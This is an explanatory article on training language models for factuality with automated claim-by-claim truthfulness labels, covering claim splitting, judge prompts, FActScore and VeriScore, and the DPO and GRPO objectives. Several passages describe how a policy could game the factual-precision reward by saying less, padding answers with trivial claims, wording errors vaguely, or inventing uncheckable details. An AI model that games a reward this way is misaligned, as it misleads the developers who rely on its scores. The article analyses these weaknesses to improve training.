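# Automated truthfulness labels for individual statements in the preference training of language models

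## What the labels are and how they reach training

Pre-training adjusts a large language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text from a very large corpus well. In preference training, which comes later, developers sample answers from the model, decide which ones are better, and adjust the weights to make the better kind more probable. Developers have usually counted an answer as better if human raters liked it more. In one variant, an answer is better if it contains fewer false statements, and a language model checks each statement separately to decide which are false.

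Neither pre-training nor training on human preferences is designed to favour true statements. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical model that, when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?". The answer is right, but pre-training penalises the model heavily whenever the training text words it differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, is penalised less. Training on human preferences does not correct this. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the standard training on human feedback makes models less factual. They also rebuilt five methods meant to fix the problem and could not fully reproduce any of the published results, so how well the method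 works has to be judged separately from how it works.

### One answer, from question to update

Tian and colleagues illustrate their own procedure with a biography of Ma. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes a paragraph according to which Ma was born in Paris in 1951, plays the flute, has performed at the Sydney Opera House, made best-selling albums with the violinist Lang Lang and began his career at ten. Another model (GPT-3.5, in their case) splits the paragraph into *claims*, single statements that a reader could check and find true or false. A *judge*, which is also a model, then compares each claim with an *evidence source*, such as Ma's Wikipedia article, and attaches a *label*: supported or not supported. Doing the same by hand gives something like this:

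| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ma's birth year is 1951 | Not supported | It is 1955 |
| Ma's birthplace is Paris | Supported | The article agrees |
| Ma is a flutist | Not supported | He is a cellist |
| Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Not supported | Suppose the article does not mention the venue |
| Lang Lang is a violinist | Not supported | He is a pianist |
| Ma's career began at ten | Not supported | He played in public as a small child |

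An answer's *detail* is $S$, the number of its claims labeled "supported", and its *factual precision* is $S/T$, where $T$ is its total number of claims. In this example, one of the six claims is labeled "supported", so the answer's detail is 1 and its factual precision is $1/6$, or about 0.17.

The policy then writes a second answer to the same prompt. Four of its five claims are supported and the fifth gives a wrong number of Grammy awards, so its precision is 0.8. The two answers form a *preference pair* with the second marked as better, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the second answer more probable and the first less probable. Some algorithms instead use the precision scores, 0.17 and 0.8, as rewards. In both cases, claims are checked only during training, and the finished model answers from its weights without looking anything up.

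The judge can be a small model. Tian and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama-1, an open model from Meta, with extra training in fact-checking. They used its labels to train three models, one of which was a Llama-1 of the same size.

### Why the label goes on the claim

Giving the whole paragraph a single label would take less work but would discard most of the signal. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which made claim-by-claim scoring standard, compares two biographies, one with 66.7% of its claims supported and the other with 10.0%. If one false statement makes an answer false, both biographies score zero, and the tie yields no preference pair for training.

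Labelling whole sentences is also too coarse. Min and colleagues found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. One of their examples, a sentence that lists television appearances by the singer and actress Ylona Garcia, contains eight facts. Human annotators judged four supported and two unsupported. They marked the other two irrelevant because they only describe shows that Wikipedia does not record her appearing in. Such sentences could be labelled "partly supported", but annotators tend to disagree about when that label applies. Checking only the start of an answer would tend to overestimate its accuracy, because the share of supported facts fell towards the end for every model in the study.

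Their formal definition is an average over claims:

$$f(y)=\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_T}{T}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $T$ the number of its claims, and $v_i$ equals 1 when the evidence source supports claim $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is $S/T$ again. A model's overall score is the mean of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. Prompts on which it abstains, by declining to answer or admitting ignorance, drop out. In the human evaluation ChatGPT abstained on 14.2% of prompts and scored 58.3%. (That figure keeps irrelevant facts in the denominator, as the arithmetic shows: supported facts made up 50.0 points of the 85.8 that remained after abstentions. On this count the Garcia sentence scores four out of eight.)

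The formula gives every claim the same weight. Calling Ma a flutist lowers an answer's score as much as naming a concert hall that his article doesn't mention, though most readers would mind the first error much more. The formula also doesn't penalize omissions, so a policy can raise its score by saying less, which is one of several forms of reward hacking.

### Why a model does the checking

People can do this work, but they are slow. Tian and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which professional fact-checkers took about 9 minutes to check one biography, and annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000. The cost reflects the number of claims, since each biography contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, depending on the model that wrote it, and the annotator had to look for each one in Wikipedia.

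Roughly $4 an answer is tolerable for an evaluation, but training needs far more answers. For their biography experiment, which trained small models on one kind of question, Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers for each of 296 people, 2,960 in all. At the rates just given, human labels would have taken some 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000, or perhaps less because these biographies were short. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts to build their pairs. Checking those answers by hand would take one person about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

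Some algorithms also need labels during training, because the policy keeps producing new answers. A person with a browser is far too slow for this, and even an automatic checker can be too slow. Chen and colleagues started with a checker that took 2 minutes per answer and cut the time to under 5 seconds by running its steps in parallel. Replacing people with automatic checkers reduces accuracy, since the checkers sometimes accept false claims and reject true ones.

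### From scores to weights

Most of the training methods start from one objective. The policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to question $x$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model; $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions; and $r$ is the reward, for instance factual precision. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. If $\beta=0.1$ and the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer with a reward of 0.8, the reward after the penalty is $0.8-0.1\times\ln 20$, or about 0.5.

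Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason also applies to judges, because a judge that labels ordinary biographies accurately may fail on the unusual text a policy learns to write as it moves away from its starting model.

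Maximising this objective directly takes reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers, receives rewards and adjusts, over and over. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same optimum from a fixed set of preference pairs. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, according to which the chance that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

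Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The better answer's chance rises to 73% with a reward gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. This describes human raters reasonably well, since they are inconsistent, but it fits factuality pairs less well. With precision as the reward, the two biographies of Ma are 0.63 apart, so the better one should win about 65% of the time, but Tian and colleagues always prefer the answer with the higher score. The model is used for these pairs because of the algebra it permits.

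The algebra goes as follows. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the penalised objective is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the last term is the same for any two answers to one question. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference of two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no explicit reward. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is how many times as readily the policy now gives answer $y$ as the starting model did. One preference pair then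 contributes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

and training minimises the average of this quantity over all the pairs. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the other one $y_l$; $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, and $\beta$ plays the same part as before. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of its rival, and the push is larger for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

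This loss ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.8 and 0.17 the same as a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50. It also ignores which claims were false. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer as a whole, which in the example includes the wrong number of Grammys. Training can distinguish false claims from true ones only over many pairs, in which false claims appear more often in the rejected answers.

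Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with scores instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems: the policy writes a group of answers to one question, and the group's average reward serves as the standard for each of them, which spares the developer a second network for predicting rewards. In the usual form, which *AgentMath* (2025) sets out, answer $i$ with reward $R_i$ has the *advantage*

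$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s+\delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, $s$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing any token's probability.

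Suppose four answers have precisions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The best answer's advantage, which is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, is about 1.3. If the precisions were 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the best answer's advantage would be about 1.4, even though one doubtful label might account for the difference. Chen and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division, so the advantages are 0.3 and 0.01. This seems safer when labels are noisy. Both versions apply the same advantage to the tokens of true and false claims within an answer.

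Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, learns from single answers marked good or bad and so needs no pairs.

### Supported, true, believed

A judge with an evidence source measures whether the source supports a claim, although the developer wants to know whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose to measure support because sources conflict and readers have to decide which to trust, but the difference between support and truth matters once developers train a model on the labels.

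A claim can be true even if the source used to check it does not support it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the rest of the web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about Hibo Wardere's memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. The sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, but labels based on Wikipedia alone clearly reject some true claims. Training on such labels teaches a model to leave out true claims that the source omits.

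A claim can also be false even when a source supports it. Alexander Graham Bell built a metal detector decades before Gerhard Fischer commercialised the device, but Fischer's Wikipedia article had the word "inventor" in its title because of his work on it. A judge that reads the title will accept the claim that Fischer invented the metal detector.

Tian and colleagues built a second kind of label on whether a model believes what it says, in the modest sense that it gives the same answer when asked again. This label needs no evidence source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a model answers it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer becomes the claim's score. The score measures confidence, which can stand in for truth because language models tend to be right more often when they are more confident. It will fail wherever a model has learned a common mistake and repeats it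 every time.

Labels from an evidence source do not show what the model believes. Suppose one policy writes that Ma was born in 1951 but answers "1955" to 18 of 20 direct questions, while another writes the same sentence but gives scattered years when asked. A judge that checks the Wikipedia article labels both sentences "not supported", although the first policy ought to write what it already knows and the second ought to say that it is not sure. FAITH, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, distinguishes these cases. It estimates from repeated samples whether the model has the knowledge and, separately, whether its answer reflects that knowledge, and its reward depends on the combination.

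## Choosing questions and splitting answers into claims

Truthfulness labels apply only to claims, and a bedtime story contains few of them. Developers therefore start with questions whose answers consist mostly of checkable statements. They can select these questions from real user prompts or have a model write new ones.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose the instructions for *FLAME* from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations for training chatbots. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to classify 3,200 instructions by whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia, and it selected 1,013. These included a request for a brief history of coffee, but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The model also selected a request to solve a cubic equation, which is harder to defend, since no encyclopedia lists its roots.

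To test whether the sorting mattered, they trained another model on factuality pairs from every instruction, including requests for stories. Its biographies were slightly more accurate than those of the model trained with sorting, with a factual precision of 46.8% against 45.0%. But it did worse on a general test of helpfulness, where an automatic rater based on GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a baseline in 46.8% of cases, against 51.7% for the model trained with sorting.

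Chen and colleagues tried using a model to filter the questions in WildChat, a large and varied collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the model was unreliable and let through many poor questions. They had Llama 4 write 7,000 new ones instead. Each request to Llama 4 contained four WildChat questions, as examples of what people ask, and two from LongFact, a benchmark whose questions call for several paragraphs of facts. They used 3,000 of the new questions for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and the other 4,000 for DPO and reinforcement learning.

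The two experiences are compatible. Lin and colleagues used only top-ranked opening messages in English, which are much cleaner than WildChat, and their experiment shows only that imperfect sorting beat no sorting. Neither group reports how often its classifier agreed with human readers. Synthetic questions have their own drawback, though. Chen and colleagues print eight of theirs, including what a DNS resolver does and how OLED screens differ from QLED ones. None of the eight asks about a particular person, place or event, even though their starting model got names, dates and numbers wrong in the sample answer they show.

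### Why the policy writes the answers

After choosing the questions, a developer could take good answers from any source, such as a model that looks things up. Lin and colleagues tried this in a pilot study on biographies with the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, and the model's answers became less accurate.

| Model | Factual precision | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 before training | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
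| The same, with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Trained to prefer the better of its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| Trained to prefer looked-up biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The looked-up biographies were far more accurate than the model's own, yet training on them made the model much worse. Lin and colleagues think this is because they contain facts the model doesn't know. Learning one person's obscure dates doesn't help the model with the next person, but the habit of stating obscure dates carries over. A second cause may be that DPO can distinguish looked-up text from the model's own by style alone, without learning anything about truth. Two answers that one model wrote to the same prompt differ less in style, so training is more likely to pick up on their accuracy. The pilot covers one small model and one kind of question,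 but it's the clearest evidence for the usual practice of sampling answers from the policy.

The answers to each question must also differ from one another, because preference training learns from comparing them. Lin and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 495 people at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model sometimes choose less probable words. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may not answer in a usable form. For general instructions, they therefore included five similar instructions with human answers in the prompt, so that the model could copy the format of those answers while drawing the facts from its own knowledge.

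### Finding the checkable sentences

Extraction turns each answer into a list of claims. Claimify, a method from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), does this in stages. A program splits the answer into sentences and passes each one to a language model (GPT-4o in the paper's experiments), along with the question and some neighbouring sentences. The model first decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It drops sentences that don't and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the checkable part. For example, "Ma, whose playing moves everyone, was born in Paris" would become "Ma was born in Paris".

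Even people find it hard to decide whether a sentence contains a factual claim. Three annotators, all familiar with language processing, made this judgment for 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Their agreement in the first practice round was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After two practice rounds and much discussion, it reached 0.72.

A poor filter for sentences without factual content can be worse than no filter. Lin and colleagues noticed that their pipeline was fact-checking sentences like "Of course.", so they had a model filter them out. The trained policy's precision then fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, and its false claims per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8. They attribute this to the filter, which in one answer kept a sentence about the American Revolution's ideals inspiring people around the world but discarded a similar one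 about the Revolution as a reminder that ordinary people can make a difference. When a filter wrongly discards a sentence, training doesn't penalize any errors in it.

VeriScore, the checker that Chen and colleagues used, handles selection, splitting and the restoring of context in a single prompt, with no separate filter. The model returns either a list of claims or a statement that there are none.

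### What goes into the prompt

A typical splitting prompt contains a one-line instruction, a few sentences that someone has already split, and the new sentence to split. Min and colleagues ask for "independent facts" and include eight examples, seven fixed and one that a search program picks because it is similar to the new sentence.

The examples in the prompt matter more than the instruction. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, kept Min and colleagues' examples but told the model to split as much as possible and add nothing. The number of claims per biography rose only from 32.6 to 32.9. They then went back to a plain instruction but split the examples differently, following Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives one thing a property or relates things to one another. In these examples, the astronaut Michael Collins's date of birth becomes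 three claims, for the month, day and year. The number of claims per biography rose to 43.5. Cutting the fixed examples from seven to one changed little, so a developer who wants different claims should rewrite the examples before adding more.

### One passage, five splits

The faulty biography of Yo-Yo Ma shows what can go wrong. A condensed excerpt reads: "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and plays the flute. He has made best-selling albums with the violinist Lang Lang." Suppose the judge has the Wikipedia articles on both musicians, and neither mentions a joint album.

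| Split | Claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Ma was born in Paris. Ma was born in 1951. Ma plays the flute. Ma has made best-selling albums with Lang Lang. Lang Lang is a violinist. | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Too coarse | As above, but with "Ma was born in Paris in 1951" as one claim | 0/4 = 0 |
| Too fine | The five good claims, plus: Ma was born. Ma plays an instrument. Ma has made albums. Lang Lang is a musician. | 5/9 = 0.56 |
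| Lost context | The good split, but with "He has made best-selling albums" as the fourth claim | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Claim never made | The good split, but with "Ma is a cellist" as the third claim | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The coarse split hides the one thing the answer gets right. The fine split nearly triples the score by adding claims that nobody would dispute and that carry almost no information. Such claims are realistic, since Wanner and colleagues' examples include "Song Kang-ho was born" and "He has music".

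In the fourth row, the judge accepts a claim about best-selling albums because it's true of Ma, and probably of Lang Lang too, but the answer said that they made the albums together. In the last row, the splitter silently corrects an error. A splitting model has usually seen many texts that call Ma a cellist, so it may write "cellist" where the answer has "flute", and the policy is then rewarded for a fact it got wrong. A splitter could also add a false claim that the answer didn't make, and the policy would be penalized for it.

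### What a change of splitter does to the score

Wanner and colleagues measured such effects on biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 language models. They changed the splitter and kept the biographies and the judge the same. The third column below gives the share of extracted claims that the original sentence makes, according to a model that compared the two.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Really in the sentence | Factual precision |
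|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues' prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Same examples, instruction to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Examples in the smallest possible parts | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Coarser examples | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Grammar-based program, output reworded by GPT-3.5 | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

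They conclude that the score is sensitive to the splitter. On these averages, most of the sensitivity comes from the grammar-based program, which turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and produced a claim that a bachelor owned a master's degree. Across the other splitters, precision varies by only 2.3 points, even though the number of claims more than doubles.

Some gaps are larger than the averages suggest. GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1% with the finest split and 56.1% under the instruction to split as much as possible. The grammar-based program ranked GPT-4 behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B, while every other splitter ranked it first. Preference pairs depend on which of two answers ranks higher, but these figures are averages over 500 answers, and Wanner and colleagues did not count how many pairs a change of splitter would reverse.

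Their remedy for invented claims is to check each claim against the sentence it came from and discard it if the sentence doesn't support it. With the finest splitter, this removed 1.2 claims per biography and raised average precision from 33.0% to 35.6%. Precision rose by 7.6 points for ChatGPT but not at all for Alpaca 7B. Refusals are a likely reason for the difference. The released biographies include replies in which a model apologises for having no information. The splitters processed these like any others, and the claims extracted from an apology are mostly invented. It would be simpler to set refusals aside before splitting.

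Checking whether a source sentence implies a claim requires a capable model. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand for this. The labels from a standard model for the task, in its better configuration, differed from theirs on 12 claims. Those from GPT-4o, when prompted to do the task, differed on five.

### Restoring the context

Splitting often separates a claim from the words that identify its subject. A judge can't assess "She has appeared in several television series" without knowing who she is. A model can rewrite the claim so that it stands alone, but the model may add too much information. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of "He was a director", taken from an answer about Quentin Tarantino. The rewrite turns this into a claim that Tarantino was an influential director of the 1930s. The judge should reject the rewritten claim, even though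 the original is true.

Their solution, DnDScore, gives the judge the short claim to check and the long, rewritten one as context. A single call to GPT-4o mini produces both. On the same 6,000 biographies, precision was 35.9% for the short claims alone, 47.7% for the rewritten claims alone, and 51.6% for the short claims with the rewritten ones as context.

Rewriting alone changed about 19% of the verdicts, mostly from "not supported" to "supported", and in nearly half of those cases it had replaced a pronoun. It also exposed some false claims. The judge had accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor", but rejected the rewritten version, which named a show in which he had no lead role. Sometimes the added context was wrong. Rewriting added another wrestler's real name to a claim that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, and the judge rejected it. When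 the short claim was marked as the one to check, the judge accepted it despite the wrong name.

The order of the steps also matters. When Wanner and colleagues restored each sentence's context before splitting it, and gave the judge the full sentence as context, precision reached 61.5%. With plain splitting, precision on the same biographies was 33.0%.

It isn't clear how much of these very large differences is improvement. Wanner and colleagues explain a few verdicts in detail but do not compare the full set with human labels. Adding the context to the short claims changed 16.5% of verdicts to "supported" and only 0.5% away from it. This would happen if the context helped the judge identify who or what a claim is about, because a judge tends to reject a claim about an unknown "she". It would also happen if a small judge accepted a claim more readily after reading the same assertion in the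 context. A developer who adopts the method ought to check some of the changed verdicts by hand.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't tell how much context a claim needs just by reading it. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but if Smith said it about electric vehicles on one podcast, a judge may find that he opposes regulation of something else and reject a true claim. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" seems to need more detail, yet only one court can be meant. They therefore test whether adding context changes the verdict. For a claim $C$, they write $C_{\max}$, a version with all the context it can carry, and retrieve evidence for each separately. If the evidence supports only one version, the missing context matters.

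Agreement between the verdicts can still mislead. A splitter may extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A judge could then accept this claim based on an article about a John Miller who designs buildings.

Some ambiguous sentences can't be resolved. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or one field at each. Claimify resolves an ambiguous sentence only if readers of the context would probably agree on its meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It also puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that they can be treated with more caution in a later step. Metropolitansky and Larson report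 that Claimify outperformed earlier methods, though by criteria they chose themselves. Dropping unclear sentences is a drawback in training, because a policy isn't penalized for an error that it words vaguely enough.

### Duplicates, and how fine to split

An answer that calls Dr. Dre a rapper in every paragraph gets credit for that claim each time unless the repeats are removed. Removing only identically worded claims catches few repeats. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed exact duplicates within sentences, they lost only 452 of 73,681 claims. Wanner and colleagues used CORE, a program that selects a subset of distinct and informative claims. It cut the finest splitter's output from 43.5 claims per biography to 24.0, while precision fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Repetition was more of a problem when they restored context before splitting, because every sentence then named and described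 its subject again, which produced more easy claims. With context restored, CORE lowered precision from 44.6% to 40.9%, and several versions of the claim about Dr. Dre still remained.

Removing duplicates thus matters more for detail than for precision. A reward that counts supported claims could nearly double from one pipeline to another for the same answer. The duplicates also weaken the case for the finest splits. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues rank splitters by how many claims they produce that the sentence supports, a measure that favours fine splitting by construction. Their own splitter comes first, with 42.3 against 20.0 for the coarsest, but CORE discarded almost half of the claims it produced.

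There is good evidence for splitting answers into claims smaller than a sentence. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found and compared this ranking with one based on human annotation. The rank correlation was 0.34 when the checker judged separate facts and 0.25 when it judged whole sentences. Smaller claims also make it easier to locate an error, and a judge can look up each one separately.

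Splitting answers further has doubtful benefits. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that there is no natural place to stop. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". They cite several studies in which smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking, and they leave claim size out of their criteria.

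Overlap between claims is a bigger problem than their size. In Wanner and colleagues' test sentence about the mathematician John Nash, Min and colleagues' prompt produced nine claims, several of which repeat an earlier one and add a detail. For example, one claim gives Nash's two degrees in mathematics, another adds the university, and another adds the year as well. If the year were wrong, one of the nine claims would fail. If he had never earned the master's degree, five would fail. A policy trained on such a list is penalized five times as much for the error about the degree as for the error about the year, only because of how the splitter divided the sentence. A sensible target is therefore one claim for each detail that could be wrong by itself, with no claim that merely restates part of another.

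Later steps cannot correct a bad split. Suppose the passage about Ma competes with an answer that gets two of its four claims right and so scores 0.50. With a good split, the passage scores 0.20 and loses. With the fine split, it scores 0.56 and wins, so DPO or GRPO would make the model more likely to repeat the claim about the flute and the wrong birth year. A more accurate judge would not help, because every label on the padded list is already correct.

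## Prompting a judge to check each claim against evidence

To label each claim, a program puts it into a prompt for the judge, along with possibly relevant passages, a definition of each label, a rule for claims that the passages don't settle, and a format for the reply. For the claim that Ma plays the flute, the judge might receive the opening of his Wikipedia article, with instructions to reply "supported" only if the text backs every part of the claim and "not supported" if the text doesn't address it. The program then extracts the label from the reply.

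### A published prompt, part by part

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for its judge, called the checker. The checker checks only numbers, and it receives questions instead of claims. To check "Ma's birth year is 1951", it would be asked what year Ma was born, and a program would compare its answer with 1951. The prompt otherwise has the usual parts.

The prompt first tells the model that it is an expert in data validation and will get reference materials and a list of questions. The model must answer every question from the materials and state its evidence before each answer. It may not make up or infer anything the materials don't explicitly mention, and it must reply "Cannot answer" if they lack the information. Each answer must be a number written in digits, without percentage signs, ranges or "k" for thousands.

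The prompt then gives a worked example with two questions, which ask how many people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2024 and in 2025. The sample document covers only 2024. The sample reply cites it and answers 50 to the first question, but leaves the second unanswered, with a note that the document doesn't cover 2025. The prompt ends with a reminder to keep to this format, followed by the real documents and questions.

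The second sample question shows the model what to do when evidence is missing, which an instruction alone may not make clear. A developer who adapts the prompt to ordinary claims would ask for a label instead of the number. The rule against inference needs more thought because, read literally, it makes the judge reject the claim that someone won a prize at 30 if the source gives the years of the birth and the prize but not the age.

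### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore check a claim

The FActScore prompt is far shorter. A search program picks some passages from Wikipedia, and the prompt consists of these passages, the claim and the words "True or False?". It contains no definitions and no rule for missing evidence. Min and colleagues label the claim by comparing the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word. If a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, they look for either word in its reply.

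This judge accepted too many false claims in some models' biographies, so FActScore adds a second test that needs no prompt. It hides each word of the claim in turn, uses another model to estimate how likely the hidden word is, and accepts the claim if the average is high enough. A claim then counts as supported only if it passes both tests. With a small Llama model as the judge, adding the second test cut the error in ChatGPT's overall score from 17.1 points to 0.4. But for PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before answering, the error rose from 0.1 points to 9.9, because the combined test was too strict.

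SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting prompt and adds two steps before the check. A model first rewrites the claim to replace vague references, then decides whether the claim is worth checking. These steps are slow and expensive. Song and colleagues report that SAFE takes 35 minutes to process 100 claims when GPT-4 handles them one after another, and they found that the second step also discarded claims that could be checked.

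Most later judges follow the order of steps that FActScore and SAFE established. VeriScore keeps this order but moves SAFE's two extra steps into extraction, so opinions and advice never reach the judge. It then searches Google using the claim as the query. The judge receives the title, link and snippet (the short extract that a search engine displays) of up to ten results and gives one verdict based on all of them.

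The number of search results to include depends partly on cost. Song and colleagues had people read the search results for 320 claims. The first result supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6% of cases, and the tenth did so in 13.3%.

Like SAFE, VeriScore combines factual precision with detail. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

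and it is 0 if $S=0$. $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for detail, which Song and colleagues set at the median number of claims per answer for each kind of question. For biographies it was 26. By that standard the faulty biography of Ma, with one supported claim out of six, scores 0.06, and the better one, with four out of five, scores 0.26. Both are far too short to do well.

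VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore's three stages with GPT-5. *VeriFastScore* (2025) attempts to speed up VeriScore, and builds on it rather than the earlier methods because it suits more kinds of question.

### Two labels or three

Song and colleagues began with three labels. A claim was supported if the search results backed every part of it, contradicted if any result conflicted with any part, and inconclusive if the results didn't settle some part or conflicted with one another about it. Annotators found 55% of the 320 claims supported, 42% inconclusive, and only nine (2.8%) contradicted, so Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". The models they tried as judges also did worse when the prompt offered three labels.

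However, the merged label combines claims that the evidence contradicts with claims that it merely fails to support. Of the 144 claims with this label, the search results contradicted only nine outright. The rest were claims like "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era", which the judge rejected because no snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. Song and colleagues looked through 40 rejected claims and found no direct evidence against them. They concede that search snippets often can't show whether such a claim is made up.

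Three labels let a developer separate claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't cover. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) have their judge label each claim "support", "refute" or "not enough info". They then train a small scoring model on only the supported and refuted claims, so that a claim the source doesn't cover never counts as an error. If refuted claims were as rare as in Song and colleagues' sample, a developer would have to label many claims to collect enough refuted ones.

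Leaving undecided claims out of the score also lets a policy invent details without penalty during training. An invented name for somebody's piano teacher, for example, will rarely contradict a source, because sources rarely mention such details. With only two labels, the invention would lower the answer's score. Two labels therefore seem safer for a direct reward on factual precision, even though they penalise some true claims. The third label is more useful for choosing examples of truth and falsehood to train another judge on, or for finding out why a judge rejects so many claims.

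### Where the evidence comes from

Searching Wikipedia takes few resources because a developer can keep a copy. Li, Wang and colleagues built a local index of it and retrieved ten documents for each claim before reinforcement learning began, so their training runs needed no search. A fixed copy also returns the same evidence every time, so researchers can repeat an experiment.

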